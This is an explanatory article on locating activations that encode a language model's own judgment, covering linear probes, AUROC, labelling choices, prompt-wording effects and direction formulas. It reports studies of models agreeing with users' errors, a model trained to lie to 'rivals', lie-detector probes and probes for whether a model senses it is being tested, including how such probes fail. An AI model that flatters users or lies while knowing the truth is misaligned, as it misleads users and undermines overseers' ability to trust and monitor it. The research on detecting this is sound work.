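# Finding the activation that encodes a language model's own judgment

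## What a model's own judgment is and what it means to find it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. People usually try to learn a model's judgment by asking it, but the reply can be misleading. A chat model that corrects a mistake in a neutral conversation may endorse the same mistake when a user insists on it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, therefore try to read the model's judgment from the numbers the network computes while producing its reply.

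A model's own judgment is its internal verdict on a question, such as whether a statement is true or which of two options is better. The judgment may be wrong, and it may differ from the model's output. A candidate readout is a quantity, computed from the network's activations, that a researcher proposes as encoding the judgment. Candidate readouts are easy to propose, but it is hard to show that one encodes the judgment and not a proxy, meaning another variable that happens to agree with the judgment on the examples tested.

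### Activations, directions and scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe the running vectors as a residual stream. A layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there:

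next vector = current vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and the feed-forward step works on each token separately. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, this means that in "The earth is round" the vector at "The" can't encode a judgment about whether the sentence is true, while the vector at "round" can.

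An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose this one has two, (3, 1). A direction is a vector in the same space, such as (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To project the activation onto the direction, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This number is the activation's score along the direction.

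A linear probe is a direction together with a constant, both of which a researcher fits to examples with known labels. With a constant of −2, the score of 2.6 becomes 0.6, and the logistic function turns 0.6 into a probability of about 0.65 that the statement is true. The method rests on what *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, presents as the linear representation hypothesis: models encode high-level concepts, perhaps including honesty, as directions or small subspaces. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, are another source of directions.)

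The usual measure of a readout is AUROC, the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. Suppose three true statements score 2.6, 1.9 and 0.7, and two false ones score 1.2 and −0.3. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a high value doesn't show where to put the cut-off between "true" and "false".

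Researchers can also change the activation in two ways while the model runs, to test whether the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. For example, adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves the activation from (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6) and raises its score from 2.6 to 4.6. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of zero.

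### Six variables in one answer

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) starts with a model that agrees with a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If we also explicitly instruct the model to agree with the user, then ask it whether the claim is true, the example involves at least six variables.

| Variable | Value in the Sydney example |
|---|---|
| True answer | The claim is false; the capital is Canberra |
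| Model's own judgment | Probably "false", though a weak model might judge the claim true |
| Answer it is about to give | "Yes", because of the instruction |
| Confidence | How sure the model is of its verdict: barely, or almost certain |
| Likelihood of the text | How probable the sentence is as a string of words; the mistake is a common one |
| Belief of a character | "True", if the prompt casts the model as a taxi driver who takes Sydney for the capital |

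On easy questions the first two rows nearly always match, so a study needs a way to identify the model's judgment without relying on the truth. Studies commonly use the model's behaviour. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) defines a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly samples five answers from the ordinary helpful assistant, with some randomness in the wording, and treats a consistent stance as the "default belief". It then discards every question that the assistant gets wrong, to keep only knowledge that the model demonstrably has. That is sensible, but the truth and the default belief then have the same label on every remaining question, so scores on those questions can't be used to distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other.

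In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead measure whether the model changes its answer. They first record the model's answers to science and mathematics questions without any context. Then they add a user with impressive credentials and a preferred answer, and count it as a lie when the model switches to the user's answer.

Pandey's experiments separate a model's judgment from its answer. In twelve open-weight models, the same small set of attention heads (the parallel units of the attention step) responds to a false statement whether the model evaluates it in isolation or is talking to a user who believes it. When Pandey silenced these heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, agreement with users' errors rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model registers the error and agrees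 anyway, and uses "lying" only for a linear signal that separates true from false assertions, with no claim about intent. If factual evaluation survives without these heads, they can't be the only place that holds the judgment, and they may hold a copy that the model uses to decide whether to object.

A probe for factual truth doesn't necessarily work on such cases either. Ying and colleagues found that probes with an AUROC above 0.95 in their own domain dropped to about 0.55 on lies that please the user. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pandey's result, because the two studies use different activations and comparisons. Pandey takes the activation at the end of the prompt and compares users who are wrong with users who are right. Ying and colleagues take activations from the model's reply and compare replies that give in to the user with replies that don't. An activation pattern that signals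 a false claim by the user may not also signal a false reply by the model.

An instruction to lie leaves its own trace in a model's activations. *Representations in Motion* (2026) followed activations across layers when the model answered honestly, lied as instructed, or tried to lie as instructed and failed. The failed lies looked like successful ones along the direction that separates honest from lying runs, but like honest answers along the direction that separates successful from failed lies. They matched neither on a true–false direction. A probe trained to distinguish "told to lie" from "told to be honest" could therefore score well by detecting only the instruction.

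A model's stated confidence is another separate quantity. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction for stated confidence is nearly orthogonal to a direction that predicts whether the model's answer is accurate. Moving an activation along one direction therefore hardly changes its score on the other.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) shows that a text's likelihood can differ from the model's judgment of its truth. OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 5 in 10 million and "The world is round and rotates" about 3 in 100 billion. The false sentence was some 18,000 times as probable because it is short and people write it often. A classifier on the model's activations gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one 62%. Odd wording could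 still mislead the classifier, which rejected "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", a true sentence with a rare word. The direction for a character's belief, the last row of the table, also seems to differ from the direction for the model's own judgment. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly orthogonal to a truth probe.

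The behavioural definitions fix the judgment in a neutral conversation, but the interesting cases aren't neutral. The verdict "false" may not survive once the user has insisted that the answer is Sydney. *Not One Belief* fits a probe on the first turn of a dialogue, freezes it, and tracks its score as the user goes on talking. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the score moved with the answer that the model kept. Either the judgment had changed, or the probe had been measuring the answer rather than the judgment all along.

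Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, study competing beliefs within a model rather than assuming it has a single verdict. They define a belief as a representation, true or false, that guides what the model does. When a prompt says "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York", for example, the competing beliefs are the model's internal representations of Paris and New York. They measure each belief's strength by how often they can decode it into text across layers and steps of the reply. Amplifying one of the two beliefs steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. If they are right, a claim about a model's judgment has to specify a time and a context, because the model's verdict on Sydney before the user speaks may differ from its verdict afterwards.

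### Why look inside instead of asking

Economists can give people a financial reason to reveal what they believe by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a language model can't collect the dollar and might not care about it. Asking the model isn't a safe substitute, because training shapes it to give reasonable-sounding answers, not to inspect its own states. But researchers can read and change every activation in a model and run it again from a clean start, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends one, and gives a respectable justification, although the recommendation in fact depends on race or gender. The model's words alone wouldn't reveal that dependence. Reading the activations also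 takes little compute, since a linear probe needs one dot product per response, as *The Geometry of Lies* notes.

The best reason to doubt that any of this is necessary comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for probabilities, others for decisions or bets. The researchers then tested whether a single hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out responses. For highly capable models, this number ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, and the models' stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of it.

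This is a problem for the view that behaviour provides too little evidence for attributing beliefs. But nothing in the three domains gave the models a reason to misreport, and the Sydney case depends on such a reason. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs change as a model reasons, and they leave open whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole, to one conversation, or to a persona.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model could have judgments of its own even if it only predicts the next token. They say that sceptics who deny this confuse a system's goal with its means. An investor, for example, may care only about returns and still need beliefs about firms. Azaria and Mitchell give a more specific reason to expect a model to judge whether a sentence is true. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a statement that this is an old misconception, while "The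 Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about the other planets. A network that distinguishes the two sentences will predict better, but whether a given network does so has to be tested.

### The first attempts

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for the verdict without telling the probe any right answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and fitted a direction that assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ so as to minimise

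(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the method from assigning 0.5 to both. On average, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A more informative test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one of the six models, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

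Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They trained a small neural network on labeled activations from five topics to classify statements from the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was little more accurate than chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences. On common facts, the accuracy of the Azaria and Mitchell probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negations. The method of Burns and colleagues scored between 50% and 57% on pairs of the form "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", where 50% is the lowest possible score. Some of the nonlinear probes had learned only which sentence in each pair contained "not".

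### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting a readout as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have since tested these conditions in experiments in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*.

The first is accuracy. The readout should be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, such as on whether Paris is the capital of France. Similarly, philosophers of interpretation have argued that someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room. The test can't include questions about free will or string theory, because nobody can supply an uncontested label. This restriction makes accuracy insufficient on its own. True sentences with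 uncontested labels tend to be easy to check online, and most Westerners accept them, so a probe for "true and easy to verify" would do as well on the test as a probe for truth. A faithful readout of the model's own judgment also has to be wrong where the model is wrong, so perfect accuracy on those questions would count against the readout.

Coherence requires the readout to respect logic and meaning. If it gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the readout should not give both claims a high score. But too many properties are coherent in this sense.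 For any sentence, the probability that it is "true and widely believed" and the probability that it is not add up to 1. The same holds if "widely believed" is replaced with any other property, so coherence alone cannot distinguish truth from these other properties.

Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that one decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Such a method would let a researcher read a model's judgment on a question nobody has the answer to. The evidence they had in 2025 was mildly discouraging, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities. Ying and colleagues have since found that probes trained on one domain can fail badly in another, but that a probe trained on all domains together did well on all of them. Uniformity still doesn't show what a probe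 detects, because a model could represent common acceptance as uniformly as truth across geography and arithmetic.

The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation the way one relies on a belief when it produces its output. If an edit pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model's answers about the two numbers should get worse. Such tests are easy for grammar, where changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is". Testing beliefs is harder because their effect depends on what the model is doing with them, and a deceptive model needs to know the right answer as much as an honest one does. In the Sydney case, successfully editing the verdict from "false" to "true" might leave the "yes" unchanged. An edit that does change the answer isn't conclusive either, since editing along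 a direction that only raises the probability of the word "yes" would change it too.

A direction can do well on uniformity but poorly on use. Ying and colleagues found that steering a model along their most general truth direction made its performance slightly worse, while steering along narrow, domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no representation in current models that satisfies all four conditions. If there is none, they see little point in attributing beliefs to these models. They also choose not to add a fifth condition about stability over time, because they think both the philosophy and the measurements are too unsettled. So if a readout flips from "false" to "true" after the user has insisted on Sydney, their conditions don't determine whether the model's judgment changed or the readout stopped tracking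 a judgment that stayed the same.

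## Labels and prompts that define the contrast

Most candidate readouts start with two groups of examples. A researcher records the model's activations on each group and looks for a direction along which the groups differ. The simplest choice is the difference between the group means. The calculation uses only the activations and the group labels, so calling the direction "truth" has no effect on the result. If the statements labeled "true" are also longer, the result may be a direction for length.

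We can sort the same statements into true and false groups by the facts or by the model's own judgment. Suppose a weak model judges "Sydney is the capital of Australia" to be true. That statement goes into the false group if we sort by the facts, but into the true group if we sort by the model's judgment. The two sortings give different directions, although the directions may be nearly parallel if the model makes few such mistakes.

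### Where the labels come from

The labels that are easiest to get come from the true answers, without any input from the model. Anyone can generate thousands of statements with known truth values from a geographical database of cities and countries. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, like most truth probes, use labels of this kind.

Labels can also be made without an answer key, by asking the model the same question repeatedly. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They calculated the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 1.09 if they split four, three and three between Naples, Rome and Berlin. They trained a linear probe to predict from a single activation whether the entropy was high or low. Kossen and colleagues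 argue that entropy is a property of the model, so the activations should encode it more directly than they encode truth, which depends on facts outside the model. Their probes transferred better to new question sets than probes trained on correctness.

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), however, probes trained on entropy failed to separate wrong answers from right ones, while probes trained on correctness succeeded, because a model can be confidently wrong. The mismatch was especially large on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This is a serious objection to using entropy to catch errors, but not to using it to find the model's own judgment, which may be mistaken. For that purpose, the drawback is that entropy measures how settled the answers are, which is closer to confidence than to a verdict. For example, entropy is 0 both for a model that always answers "Canberra"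 and for one that always answers "Sydney".

The answer a model gives repeatedly is a better label of its judgment than how much its answers vary. The five-answer test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* could supply such labels if it kept the questions that the model gets wrong.

Preferences have no correct answers to use as labels, so the labels have to come from the model's choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to carry out. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more reliably the model chooses that task. They fitted a linear probe to the utilities of 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

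A probe could achieve some of this just by detecting the topic, for instance if the model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about but has no part in the choice, and it did worse. When they left a whole topic out of training, the original probes' correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

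Labels derived from a model's choices depend on the character the model is playing. When a prompt cast the model as an evil persona, the resulting utilities correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. A researcher who wants the assistant's preferences therefore has to collect choices while the model is playing the assistant.

### Why the model's mistakes matter

Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements and gets 980 of them right. Labels based on the truth and labels based on the model's judgment then differ only on the 20 statements it gets wrong. A perfect readout of the judgment would match the truth 98% of the time, so most people would accept it as an excellent truth probe. Only those 20 statements can provide evidence about whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's judgment.

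Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built an experiment around such mistakes. Lu sampled eight answers to each of several thousand questions about mathematics and films, and kept the questions to which a model had given at least one right and one wrong answer. In a separate turn, the model then said whether it believed its answer was correct. For example, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then endorse this answer with a probability of 86%. Lu took the activation from the end of the answer, before the follow-up question, and dropped answers on which the model's verdict was lukewarm. This leaves four groups:

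| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Where correctness and endorsement agree, a probe for correctness contrasts A with D. If the letters stand for the mean activations of the groups, this contrast is the sum of two others:

A − D = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] + ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The first bracket compares endorsed answers with rejected ones, and the second compares correct answers with wrong ones. We can find out which of the two dominates by comparing the scores of B and C. B should score higher than C if the direction encodes correctness, and lower if it encodes the model's judgment.

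Lu found that C usually scored higher than B, even on a direction fitted to correctness labels without any information about endorsement. Lu fitted this direction on mathematics and tested it on films, or the reverse, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The AUROC for ranking C above B was between 0.57 and 0.87 in all eight cases. A model that has settled on 197 may never have computed 196, so its activations would contain nothing from which a probe could learn that the answer is wrong.

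This helps anyone looking for the model's judgment, since a probe trained with the "wrong" labels can still follow it. But endorsement is only part of the model's output. Lu points out that it may reflect how familiar or fluent the answer seems, or the model's commitment to an answer it has already given.

Another weakness of correctness labels is that models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They compared these with probes that made the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same question. The second set of probes did about as well in mathematics, and on factual questions for two of the three models. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical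 ones, so a probe can do well by estimating how hard a question is.

When Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none in mathematics. They trained the probes on the full set of questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, the probe could have exploited the fact that one model's success always meant the other's failure.

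### Statements on which the model has no verdict

So far we have assumed that the model has a verdict on every statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that correct labels don't record what a model knows. We can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. In that case, if we label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, we train the probe on a verdict the model doesn't have.

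Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three classes instead of two. Let K be the knowledge that the model acquired in training, and let ζ and ξ be thresholds for sufficient support. A statement φ is then

- true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed examples of a third class, statements about things a model has never seen. Nobody can list those things, so they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled the invented ones true or false, even with a procedure that let the probes abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL, learned a separate direction for each class and did better,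 including on topics outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. Their effective number of dimensions was 1.93, and it would be 1 if they lay on one axis.

The objection is sound, but this remedy only partly answers it. The labels "true" and "false" still come from databases, so if a model has learned something false about Riga, sAwMIL, like the older probes, trains on a label that doesn't match what the model believes. The third class may also be flawed, because invented names look odd as words and a direction for "neither" may partly be a direction for unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as a stand-in for ignorance.

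In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters which class these statements go into. They moved invented statements, or fictional ones such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and counted the true statements that it no longer classified as true. The median share across 21 models stayed below 2% for cities and below 8% for word definitions.

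The models' answers were much less stable. When 100 invented statements preceded the question, the median model stopped answering "true" for about half of the city statements it had previously labeled true. So a researcher can probably get a usable classification of ordinary truths without deciding where to place the third class. That choice matters more for statements in the third class, which would often interest an auditor of a model's knowledge.

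### Labels that coincide on every training example

In the cases above, the competing labels differed on at least a few examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the case where they never differ, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. The experiments use a simple game. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

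| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally asks, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally asks, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival asks, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival asks, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, where the model answers honestly, the columns for the truth and the prescribed answer are identical. Training a probe on these trials alone would therefore produce the same probe whichever column the researcher used as the label. The columns are opposites on rival trials, so this probe can't predict both well there.

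The probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer always sum to 1 on rival trials, whatever the model computes, because the two labels are opposite on every such trial. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials where the true bit is 1, and scores of 0.5 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. A trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The labels are reversed for the prescribed answer, so the other three pairs count as correct and the AUROC is 0.75.

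Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it did so on every rival trial in the evaluation. Each trial used a new pair of letters to stand for 0 and 1, so that the answer's letter didn't reveal the bit. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit.

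(An AUROC of 0.006 is also far from an absence of information, since reversing the probe's sign would turn it into 0.994. The reversed probe would then be wrong about allies if it really tracks the prescribed answer. The mixed probe has to get both groups right, and a linear probe can't do that from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone.)

The aliasing argument doesn't predict which variable an ally-only probe will follow. Two other models in the study learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and on those models the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The training labels are compatible with either outcome, so a researcher has to look at rival trials to find out which variable the probe follows.

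The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It does show that the true bit was still linearly recoverable.

The other limit matters more for studying judgment. The prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of the input. To check this, Jayabahu tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, under an instruction to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, while a stated bit was already readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models that had to infer the bit lied reliably, so the most striking result, a model that lies consistently while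 its activations still reveal the truth, comes only from the version with the stated bit.

Fitting a new probe for each condition can also make comparisons between conditions misleading. Jayabahu wrote 15 system prompts about deceiving rivals for Llama-3.1-8B, fitted a probe on only the ally trials under one of them, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that some prompts reverse the model's representation of truth.

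For one prompt, the refitted and frozen probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so both would have passed the usual validation. On the same rival trials, however, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Freezing isn't always better. Mixed probes frozen on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit, where refitted probes reached 1.000.

### How much depends on the wording

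Many studies create their two groups with a pair of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which one prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers then insert the same true sentence as the model's reply to both prompts and drop its last five tokens, so that the activations come from before the sentence has stated a fact. The model hasn't lied in either group, so the label indicates only which instruction it received.

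As Jayabahu points out, we can calculate how often such a label would agree with the label "the model lied" if the model wrote its own replies. With equal numbers of both instructions,

agreement = ½[(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

If a model never lies in the first case and lies 80% of the time in the second, the labels agree on 90% of trials. If it always obeys, the labels agree on every trial and are perfectly aliased again.

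Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, training facts, layer and token. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares partly reflect how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers. But wording also had a large absolute effect. On a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair written specifically about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697.

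Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, isolates the wording more strictly, but for a different concept, whether a model represents that it is taking a test. Researchers look for this representation by contrasting prompts that describe an evaluation with prompts that describe ordinary use, the same construction others use for truth. Noël wrote six descriptions of each kind and crossed them to get 36 pairs, all wrapped around identical tasks. A model's score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

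Noël then asked whether larger models have higher scores, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One evaluation prompt described a trial watched by an oversight team. The correlation between score and model size was +0.94 when Noël contrasted this prompt with one about an agent halfway through a user's job, and −0.82 when the other prompt described a private everyday chat. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign of the correlation, and both results fall within the range Noël obtained by changing the prompts.

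Noël split the test items into halves, and the size trend for a given pair of prompts was similar in both (a reliability of 0.87 after correction for length). So although the trend was measured on only four models, it comes largely from the pair of prompts rather than from noise. Two other model families also produced correlations of both signs.

The directions themselves show the same dependence. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Most of the problem was that different prompts ranked the models differently, which testing on more items can't fix. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison based on one pair of prompts at 0.018, on a scale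 where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompts to 0.541.

Noël also built directions with no consistent content, for example by randomly flipping the sign of the contrast between the two members of each training pair before averaging. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores published in one of the earlier studies. They could score this high because the two classes in the test set look different on the surface. One consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. The scoring method also helps, since it picks the best layer and ignores the sign.

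Noël's results compare models with each other, and they don't show that models lack a representation of being tested. A low cosine similarity also doesn't always matter in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fitted directions to the same data with seven prompt templates. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but steering with them had similar effects on behaviour. Several directions may be good enough for changing what a model does. But it is harder to defend the claim that one of them is the model's judgment if another template would have produced a rather different direction.

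### Building a contrast for the judgment

To look for the judgment in the Sydney case, a researcher could start with a table that has a row for each trial and a column for each variable that might matter: the truth of the claim, the model's verdict in a neutral conversation, the user's opinion, the model's reply, and the word or letter that expresses the reply. If two columns always agree or always disagree, the fit can't separate them, and the table needs rows that break the pattern. Here that means adding users who deny true claims, claims that the model gets wrong in a neutral conversation, and replies in which the model keeps its neutral verdict although the user disagrees. Randomly assigning letters to "yes" and "no" separates the reply from its wording.

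The verdict column should be based on the model's repeated answers in the neutral conversation, including the wrong ones. Claims without a consistent answer should form a separate class. If two columns agree on nearly every row, the score that matters is the one on the rows where they differ, and a report should also give the number of those rows.

It is better to write several prompts for each side of the contrast, pair every prompt on one side with every prompt on the other, and publish the score for each pair than to publish one score or an average. Noël estimates that a sound comparison between models needs about nine pairs if the models differ as much as published results suggest, and ten for OLMo-2, a family in which Noël measured the differences directly. No number of pairs would have been enough for the Qwen2.5 models. The baseline is the score of a direction without content, measured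 in the same way. Comparisons across prompts or stages of training should include a frozen probe alongside the refitted ones.

The hardest rows to fill are those where the model judges one thing and says another. In Jayabahu's game, the experimenter can produce them by setting the bit and deciding who the rivals are. A company that monitors a model it has never caught lying has no such examples to train on. In the Sydney case, we can produce them by adding an insistent user, but we label them with the verdict the model gave before the user spoke. If the user's insistence changes the model's judgment as well as its reply, those labels are wrong.

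## Computing a direction from activations

Once the examples have labels, a researcher has a table of activations with one row per example and has to reduce it to a single direction. Several standard formulas do this. On the same table, they can give nearly perpendicular directions, even though each direction separates the examples well.

### The difference in means and its correction

The simplest formula takes the mean activation of the examples labeled "true", μ₁, and subtracts the mean of those labeled "false", μ₀:

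δ = μ₁ − μ₀

This method needs labels but no tuning. Its weakness is that it uses only the two averages, so it doesn't account for how widely the activations scatter around them or whether the entries of an activation tend to rise and fall together.

The covariance matrix Σ holds this missing information. It lists the variance of each entry within the groups and the covariance of each pair of entries. The corrected direction is

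w = Σ⁻¹δ

This formula is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the plain difference as its estimate of the truth direction and applies the correction only when classifying other statements from the same dataset.

Suppose activations have two entries, and true statements exceed false ones by 2 on the first entry and by 1 on the second, so δ = (2, 1). Within each group both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then

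Σ⁻¹δ = (2 − 0.8 × 1, 1 − 0.8 × 2) / 0.36 = (3.33, −1.67),

which points along (2, −1). The negative weight may look like a mistake, since the second entry is higher for true statements. But most of the noise in the two entries is shared, so subtracting half of the second entry from the first removes a lot of noise and only a little of the signal.

If both groups follow normal distributions with this covariance, the AUROC of any direction w is

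AUROC = Φ( w·δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is the average gap between the scores of a true and a false statement, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that gap.

| Direction | Average gap, w·δ | Variance of the score, wᵀΣw | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the difference in means | 5 | 8.2 | 0.89 |
| (2, −1), the corrected difference | 3 | 1.8 | 0.94 |
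| (14, −13) | 15 | 73.8 | 0.89 |

The cosine between the plain and the corrected difference is only 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The direction in the last row doesn't come from any method, yet it has exactly the same AUROC as the difference in means, and the cosine between the two is 0.35. So even with two dimensions instead of thousands, we can infer rather little about where a direction points from the fact that it separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.89.

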